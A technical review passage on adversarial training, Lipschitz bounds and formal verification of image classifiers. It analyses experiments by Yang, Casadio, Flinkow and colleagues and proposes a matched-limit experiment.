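The theorem doesn't cover standard cross-entropy, which Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann discuss separately. The search has the same back-and-forth form, but the prediction minus the target now determines the output direction. In the two-input classifier, all four corners of the ball change some logit by 0.4, so a search on logit distance ranks them equally. A search on cross-entropy picks (0.4, 0.6), where the margin falls most.

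With two classes and an affine network, the worst cross-entropy is

ln(1 + e^−(m − εs))

where m is the clean margin and s is the slope of the margin. Training can reduce this loss by flattening the function or by raising the margin. For A, m − εs is 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 2. Cutting the slope by 10 raises this to 3, but so does raising the intercept by 1. The operator-norm penalty offers no such choice, because raising the intercept leaves the Jacobian unchanged.

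Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann trained seven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and computed all the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian at 200 test images and their perturbed copies. Adversarial training and a direct penalty on the largest singular value both reduced these values substantially. Penalising the norms of the weight matrices had almost no effect on them, although the researchers had tuned all the penalties to give the same clean accuracy as adversarial training.

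The adversarially trained network was also much closer to affine around the data. Its Jacobian at the clean input predicted the hidden layer well throughout a ball of roughly the training radius, even in the adversarial direction. The equivalence may therefore hold approximately in balls larger than a single affine piece. However, adversarial training did not enlarge the affine pieces at random inputs far from the data.

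### Measured slopes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared the slopes of models trained by different methods. They searched the ε-ball around each test image for the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios over the images. They measured input change with the max norm and output change as the sum of the absolute changes in all the outputs. Each search took ten steps of size ε/5.

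The table shows some of their results. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes. Gradient regularisation penalises slope without a PGD search.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: under attack (%) | CIFAR-10: ratio | MNIST: ratio | Restricted ImageNet: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 | 67.25 | 32,228.51 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 | 26.05 | 886.75 |
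| Adversarial | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 | 8.84 | 287.97 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 | 2.87 | 200.90 |

Adversarial training reduced the average ratio by a factor of 8 on MNIST (for the smaller of two networks), 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. So adversarial training made these networks much flatter, even though a low worst-case loss permits steep slopes.

Each ratio is a lower estimate, because the search can miss a steeper direction. It could also miss a steep change very close to the clean input, like the one in C. The singular values that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann measured at the clean inputs make this less of a concern, but they describe a hidden layer, not the logits.

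The more robust methods are broadly also the smoother ones, as Yang and colleagues conclude, but slope alone does not explain their results. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and adversarial training produce networks with nearly equal slopes, yet the adversarially trained network is twice as accurate under attack.

The margins probably explain the difference. With a ratio of 26.23, the ten outputs can move by at most 0.81 in total within a ball of radius 0.031, and an attack can change the class only if the margin is smaller than that movement. The attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 40 percentage points, so many of its margins must have been small, unless the ratios on those images were far above average. The network trained with gradient regularisation lost 59 points at about the same ratio, which suggests that its margins were even smaller.

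*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) points out that these ratios apply to logits and that Lipschitz constants are much smaller for probabilities. It estimates these constants with a PGD search that treats each class separately, and concludes from a network trained with TRADES that they are not large in robust networks.

More recent measurements mostly concern other training methods. Han and Kim report the max-norm local Lipschitz constant over all pairs of inputs in a ball. For one convolutional network, it was 65.95 after adversarial training, 20.82 after certified training (which includes computed bounds on the outputs in the loss) and 16.63 with their own method. The constant was therefore about three times as large after adversarial training as after certified training. None of the three figures is for an ordinarily trained network,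 so they can't show how much adversarial training lowered the constant. They also aren't comparable with the 2020 ratios, which use a different output norm and only pairs that include the clean input.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified upper bounds on local slopes, which a search cannot provide. It compares an ordinary MNIST network with one trained to have a small Jacobian, using balls of several sizes around 20 random points. The bounds vary more between points when the balls are smaller, so an average over data points can hide steep places. Similar bounds for adversarially trained networks would show how much steepness the 2020 search missed.

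### Whether separated classes allow a smooth, accurate network

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by ten percentage points in these experiments. Yang and colleagues argue that an accurate, robust and smooth classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, contrary to some researchers' earlier argument that such a loss is inevitable.

They call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, their classifier computes

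fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and chooses the class with the smallest value. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some distance changes each fᵢ by at most that distance divided by r, so the Lipschitz constant is 1/r. At a member of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Within distance r, f_y can rise to at most 1 and the others can fall to no less than 1, so class y keeps the smallest value, with a tie possible only at distance r itself.

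For two classes, the margin is half the difference between the two values. In the earlier example, the points are at 0 for class 1 and 0.3 for class 2, so r = 0.15. The margin for class 1 is 1 at the first point and falls to −1 at the second with a slope of 6.7. With ε = 0.1, the lowest margin in the ball around the first point is 0.33, so the predicted class stays the same throughout that ball.

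Standard adversarial training would not stop at this solution, because its worst-case cross-entropy is still 0.54. Multiplying the logits by ten lowers this loss to 0.035 and raises the slope to 67, without changing any prediction. Training on cross-entropy therefore may not find a smooth classifier even when one exists.

To check whether real classes are separated, Yang and colleagues measured max-norm distances between images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

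| Data set | Usual ε | Distance needed, 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The training distance for SVHN excludes three of the 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and noisy images.

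These distances support Casadio and colleagues' claim that overlapping balls are rare in single-label data sets, at least for these radii. But on CIFAR-10, balls around differently labelled images start to overlap at a radius of 0.106, so classification robustness cannot hold for every training image at the radius of 0.3 that Fischer and colleagues used.

Yang and colleagues use the same idea against an example by Tsipras and colleagues in which every accurate classifier is vulnerable. The classes in that example overlap, because the first feature is the label with occasional random flips and the others have unbounded Gaussian noise. The proof also applies only when ε is at least the distance between the class averages of the Gaussian features. In the image data, the usual ε is much smaller than the separation between classes.

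A function can be robust at the data points without being smooth elsewhere. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) gives the example of two points from different classes with a hard threshold halfway between them. The output is constant around each point up to the threshold, so all the local robustness properties hold in balls that don't reach it. Yet the function has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole space. If the points are very close together, any network that separates them must be steep somewhere between them.

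The main weakness of the separation argument is that its classifier must be built from every possible member of each class. The theorem assumes separation for the whole distribution, while the measurements cover only the images in the data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that closer pairs of images from different classes must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. But a test image far from every training image of another class may be just as far from those of its own, in which case its distances to the training images don't determine its label.

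Their results also suggest that robustness is harder to achieve on new images than on training images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of training images under attack, but only 43.51% of test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that robust classifiers that generalise well are hard to learn, and that the amount of training data matters greatly.

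Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training. When they added it to adversarial training on SVHN, accuracy under attack rose from 54.17% to 57.90% and the average ratio fell from 16.51 to 11.68. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 43.51% to 43.07% and the ratio rose from 26.23 to 31.59, although the gap between training and test accuracy under attack shrank by about six percentage points.

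## Networks trained for one property and tested on another

Adversarial training makes a network's output less sensitive to changes in its input, although the training loss doesn't require this, so training for one property can affect another. Measuring such side effects requires training a separate network for each property and testing every network on every property. Casadio and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on two image datasets.

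One data set was Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 × 28 pixels. The other was a German traffic-sign benchmark reduced to ten classes, with 12,660 training images and 4,170 test images, all greyscale and 48 × 48 pixels. Except for one 18-layer convolutional network, the networks had a single hidden layer of ReLU units and ten outputs clamped between −100 and 100. The hidden layer had 100 units in the networks for the attack tests and 30 in those for the verifier Marabou, which scales poorly to larger networks.

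The constraint losses came from DL2 and had a weight of 0.2, alongside cross-entropy at full weight. The settings were ε = 0.1, δ = 10, η = 0.52 and L = 10, and distances were measured in the max norm. For comparison, Casadio and colleagues trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy (the baseline), adversarial training and two kinds of data augmentation. The table gives the accuracy of the 100-unit networks on unperturbed test images, in percent.

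| Training | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Augmentation, random | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| Augmentation, fast gradient sign | 88.8 | 94.5 |
| Adversarial | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| Output-distance | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| Strong classification | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Lipschitz | 86.6 | 93.1 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on clothing and 8.9 on traffic signs, while no constraint loss lowered it by more than 1.6 points. This difference is partly due to how the losses were weighted, since only the constraint methods keep the clean loss. With a larger weight on the constraint, these methods might have produced more robust but less accurate networks.

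### Results under attack

The attacks used PGD at a range of radii. Adversarial training gave the best defence against violations of output-distance and strong classification robustness, closely followed by Lipschitz training. Output-distance training helped less than either, even against attacks on output-distance robustness, the property it targets.

Hardly any network withstood the Lipschitz attacks, even with adversarial training. The exception was the Fashion-MNIST network with Lipschitz training, which showed some resistance. Casadio and colleagues take this to confirm that a stronger property is harder to obtain. But their settings made Lipschitz attacks much easier than output-distance attacks. At a radius of 0.1, a Lipschitz attack succeeds if it moves an output by more than 1, while an output-distance attack has to move an output by more than 10. The two limits are equal only at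 a radius of 1, the full range from black to white.

Training for strong classification robustness did not improve resistance to output-distance attacks. According to the paper's main text, output-distance training did not help against strong classification attacks either, but the appendix reports a moderate improvement.

Data augmentation made the small networks less robust than the baseline, which surprised Casadio and colleagues. In the 18-layer network it improved robustness over the baseline, but by less than the constraint losses did.

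Longer training may explain part of the harm in the small networks. Adding two images for every original triples the data, so 100 epochs contain three times as many weight updates. Cross-entropy keeps increasing the scores, as Béthune and colleagues saw in their MNIST network. Larger scores change more under the same perturbation and exceed a fixed limit of δ = 10 more often, even if the decision boundary stays where it was. Longer training less easily explains why augmentation also did badly against strong classification attacks.

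### Results from the verifier

Marabou checked 200 test images from each data set. The table shows the percentage of images for which each property held.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST: classification | Fashion-MNIST: output-distance | Fashion-MNIST: Lipschitz | Traffic signs: classification | Traffic signs: output-distance | Traffic signs: Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
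| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output-distance | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100 | 0 | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

There is no verified result for adversarial training, the best method under attack. With 200 images, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.5, but 65.8 is not. It matches 131 out of 199, so perhaps one image was dropped. The paper doesn't report how many cases Marabou failed to resolve in time.

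Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one, and they recommend Lipschitz training for proving output-distance robustness. They base this advice on gains from 65.8% to 100% on clothing and from 24% to 97% on traffic signs.

The other pair of properties gives the claim almost no support. Strong classification training raised classification robustness from 1.5% to 2.0% on clothing and from 0.5% to 1.0% on traffic signs, an increase of one image in each case.

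Each cell also comes from a single network. Flinkow and colleagues trained five networks per method in their 2026 experiments, and for one method the share of images with verified classification robustness had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across the five. Much of the rise from 2% to 34% on clothing could therefore be due to chance. The output-distance gains are less likely to be, because they are large on both data sets.

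### The limits did not match

Lipschitz training differed in form from output-distance training and was also stricter, with a limit of 1 at the edge of the ball instead of 10. Marabou then tested both networks for output-distance robustness with the limit of 10.

DL2's loss falls to zero as soon as PGD finds no output change above the limit. Output-distance training with δ = 10 therefore tends to leave the largest changes close to 10, and the network fails verification if PGD missed a change of even 10.1. A Lipschitz-trained network whose outputs change by 3 far exceeds its own training limit but still passes the output-distance test, because 3 is well below 10.

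The one-input networks A and C separate the effects of strictness from the effects of form. A's output is a straight line with slope 30. C's output rises by 0.8 within 0.01 of the clean input and then stays level.

| Training constraint | Change allowed at the edge | Effect on A | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-distance, δ = 10 | 10 | none | none |
| Lipschitz, L = 100 | 10 | none | none |
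| Output-distance, δ = 1 | 1 | slope falls to 10 | none |
| Lipschitz, L = 10 | 1 | slope falls to 10 | steep part flattens, if the search finds it |

For A, only strictness matters. Form matters for C, whose violation lies well inside the ball.

It is doubtful that training in this experiment ever reached such interior violations. At the edge of the ball, the Lipschitz loss is

max(0, output change − 10 × 0.1) = max(0, output change − 1)

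which is exactly the output-distance loss with δ = 1. Under the max norm, an input is at the edge as soon as one pixel has changed by the full ε, and PGD usually pushes many pixels that far. If most searches ended there, Lipschitz training was in effect output-distance training with a stricter δ.

The strictness of the limit would also explain a result that Casadio and colleagues say does not follow from their theory. Lipschitz training raised classification robustness on clothing to 34%, compared with 2% from strong classification training. If no output moves by more than 10, the class is guaranteed not to change only where the clean margin is above 20, whereas with a limit of 1, a margin above 2 is enough. A stricter limit, whatever its form, should therefore protect the class of many more images.

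On traffic signs, output-distance robustness reached 97%, but classification robustness hardly rose. An image must keep its class if its outputs move by at most 10 and its margin is above 20. So if Marabou resolved every case, at most 7.5% of these images had a margin above 20. The network's scores were probably small. A network can meet a fixed δ by shrinking all its scores without moving the decision boundary, which may partly explain the 97%.

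The 2026 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues show how much an easier test of the same form of property can change a result. They verified each network at the radius used in training and again at half that radius. The table gives the percentage of images for which the property was proved, averaged over repeated runs. The clothing/footwear property requires the true class of a garment to score higher than every footwear class, and the true class of an item of footwear to score higher than every garment class.

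| Property and data set | Baseline, full radius | Baseline, half radius | DL2, full radius | DL2, half radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification, MNIST | 2.0 | 66.6 | 24.2 | 95.6 |
| Strong classification, Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 41.0 | 15.2 | 85.0 |
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 19.0 | 54.0 | 31.0 | 85.6 |
| Classification, MNIST | 0 | 0 | 10.4 | 38.6 |

Halving the radius helped most baselines too, because a smaller ball contains fewer violations. The DL2 networks gained more in every row, as one would expect if training had left them just short of their target. This evidence is indirect because it comes from relaxing ε instead of δ. Still, the gains of 55 to 71 percentage points in the first three rows are similar in size to those Casadio and colleagues attribute to the stronger property.

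### Whether η limited a probability or a raw score

The paper describes strong classification robustness inconsistently. Its theoretical argument assumes a softmax layer, so η = 0.52 is a probability, but the networks in its experiments returned clamped raw scores.

Training must have used softmax somewhere, because the paper's cross-entropy formula takes the logarithm of each output, which is impossible for a negative score. It is unclear whether the constraint loss also used the resulting probabilities. The verification results contain no row for strong classification robustness, which weakly suggests that η applied to probabilities, since Marabou could not have checked those but could easily have checked a raw score against 0.52.

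If η did apply to raw scores, the constraint was very weak. It required a score of only 0.52 on a scale that reaches 100, and it placed no limit on the other classes. That would explain why this training had so little effect.

The follow-up by Flinkow and colleagues required the logit (raw score) of the true class to stay above a threshold, which was 0.6 for Fashion-MNIST. With QLL, they verified this for 99.0% of the images they checked, but the networks classified only 86.7% of test images correctly. About one image in eight must therefore have met the requirement and still been misclassified. This could not happen with a threshold of 0.6 on probabilities, because they sum to 1 and no other class could then score higher.

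They therefore call classification robustness the stronger property, reversing the order in the earlier paper. Neither order is right in general for raw scores. A true-class score of 0.5 can be the largest of the ten and still fall below the threshold, so an unchanged class doesn't guarantee a high score either.

The other two limits clearly applied to raw scores. No probability can change by more than 1, so every network would have met a limit of δ = 10 on probabilities, but the baseline failed the δ = 10 limit on at least 99.5% of images.

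### Why no image passed the Lipschitz test

All eight networks scored 0% on Lipschitz robustness, including those trained for it. When discussing the results, Casadio and colleagues say that the networks fail to satisfy the property, but in their conclusion they say that the property is "not yet feasible" for solvers such as Marabou. The paper doesn't report how many cases were unresolved, which would help to decide between these explanations.

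Other entries in the verification table suggest that many of the failures were real. A network with Lipschitz robustness at L = 10 keeps the class of every image with a margin above 2, so if Marabou found an actual change of class on such an image, the network must also violate the Lipschitz bound. The Lipschitz-trained networks failed the classification test on 66% of clothing images and 95.5% of traffic signs. Many of these images probably had a margin above 2, since a margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of only 0.88 when there are two classes.

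This argument doesn't cover the 34% of clothing images whose class Marabou proved to be stable. It would be odd if none of them passed, because PGD found no Lipschitz violations for some images in the larger version of that network. But PGD may have missed violations, or the larger network may have been smoother.

The way the verifier receives the question could also produce a score of exactly zero. To refute Lipschitz robustness, a verifier looks for an input where

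output change > L × input change

Solvers based on linear programming normally cannot express "greater than", so they use "at least" instead. At the clean input, the changes in input and output are both zero, and zero is at least zero, so the clean input counts as a violation for every network, even one with a constant output. Network D has a slope of 5 and therefore satisfies L = 10, but this search would reject it at x = 0. For output-distance robustness, the same replacement matters only if an output moves by exactly 10. This explanation is a conjecture because the paper doesn't describe its encoding.

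The condition is otherwise decidable in principle. Under the max norm, the output change has to exceed L times the change in every pixel. That gives two linear conditions per pixel, or 1,568 for a clothing image and 4,608 for a traffic sign. Marabou would have to search once for each of the ten outputs in each direction, and so many conditions may well slow it down.

Two inexpensive checks could show where the zeros came from. The first is to run the same test on a network with a constant output, which must pass if the encoding is sound. If it fails, the developer can allow a small tolerance, such as

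output change ≤ L × input change + 0.001

The clean input then no longer counts as a violation, at the price of a slightly weaker guarantee.

The other check is to compute the Jacobian at each clean image and add up the absolute values in each row. If any row adds up to more than 10, the network violates the bound arbitrarily close to the image, so the failure is real. For a network with 30 hidden units, this takes one small matrix product per image. On clothing images, a row stays within the limit only if its average absolute derivative per pixel is at most 10/784, or about 0.013.

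Slopes this gentle are possible in a useful classifier. In the adversarially trained MNIST network that Yang and colleagues measured, the average ratio was below 10 even when the changes in all ten outputs were added together. That figure comes from a search on a different network with easier images, but it suggests that L = 10 was unlikely to be unattainable.

### An experiment with matched limits

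To separate form from strictness, an experiment needs output-distance and Lipschitz constraints that allow the same change at the edge of the ball, so that δ = Lε. With ε = 0.1, four networks would be enough for each data set:

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Output-distance | δ = 1 | δ = 10 |
| Lipschitz | L = 10 | L = 100 |

Casadio and colleagues trained a loose output-distance network and a strict Lipschitz network, so the two networks they compared differ in both the property trained for and its strictness.

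Marabou would test all four networks for output-distance robustness at δ = 1 and δ = 10, for Lipschitz robustness at both values of L, and for classification robustness. If strictness explains the original result, the two strict networks will do about equally well at δ = 10, and both will beat the loose ones. If the Lipschitz form itself helps, the strict Lipschitz network will also beat the strict output-distance network.

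The classification test is needed because it does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. A network that has only shrunk its outputs will do better on the other tests but not on this one. The networks being compared should also have similar clean accuracy, if necessary after adjusting the weight of the constraint, because a network can become more robust by becoming less accurate.

The experiment should record how far from the clean image each inner search ends. If every search ends at the edge, the two strict networks have trained on the same loss and any difference between them is chance. The Lipschitz form can matter only if some searches start close to the clean image and stay there long enough to find steep changes. Each network also needs several training runs because the 2026 results varied.

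### Later comparisons

Later work by this group and its collaborators has mostly compared logics instead of properties. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues revised their comparison of DL2 and the fuzzy logics, using PGD to search for violations outside the training data. They also used GradNorm to balance the losses, because a badly tuned weight had put some logics at a disadvantage. For the version published in 2025, they used a verifier to check whether the trained networks met their constraints. In their later framework paper, they cite the result as confirmation that training with such losses gives almost no formal guarantees.

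The framework paper tested the gliding drone's baseline controller on all four requirements, but tested each of the other controllers only on the requirement it was trained for. Flinkow and colleagues chose a Lipschitz bound for the drone partly because they regard it as the strongest form of robustness, citing Casadio and colleagues. But Casadio and colleagues rank Lipschitz robustness only above output-distance robustness, and find no such order between it and classification robustness.

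The original comparison used data augmentation as a stand-in for training on classification robustness. In the 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues trained for the property directly. With QLL, they verified it for 46.0% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.2 and 23.2% of Fashion-MNIST images, compared with none for the baseline. Another 30.0% of the MNIST cases remained unresolved. Training directly for an unchanged class can therefore make robustness provable for some images, though the share is modest and varies widely between runs.

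These networks would also have allowed a cleaner test of whether training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one. If the true class has the highest logit of all ten, it also has a higher logit than every class in the opposite group, so classification robustness implies the clothing/footwear property at the same radius. Both properties compare logits, so there is no δ or L to match. Flinkow and colleagues trained Fashion-MNIST networks for each property, but at different radii (0.2 and 0.1), and tested each network only on its own property. Training both kinds of network at the same radius and verifying the classification networks for the clothing/footwear property would need no new method.
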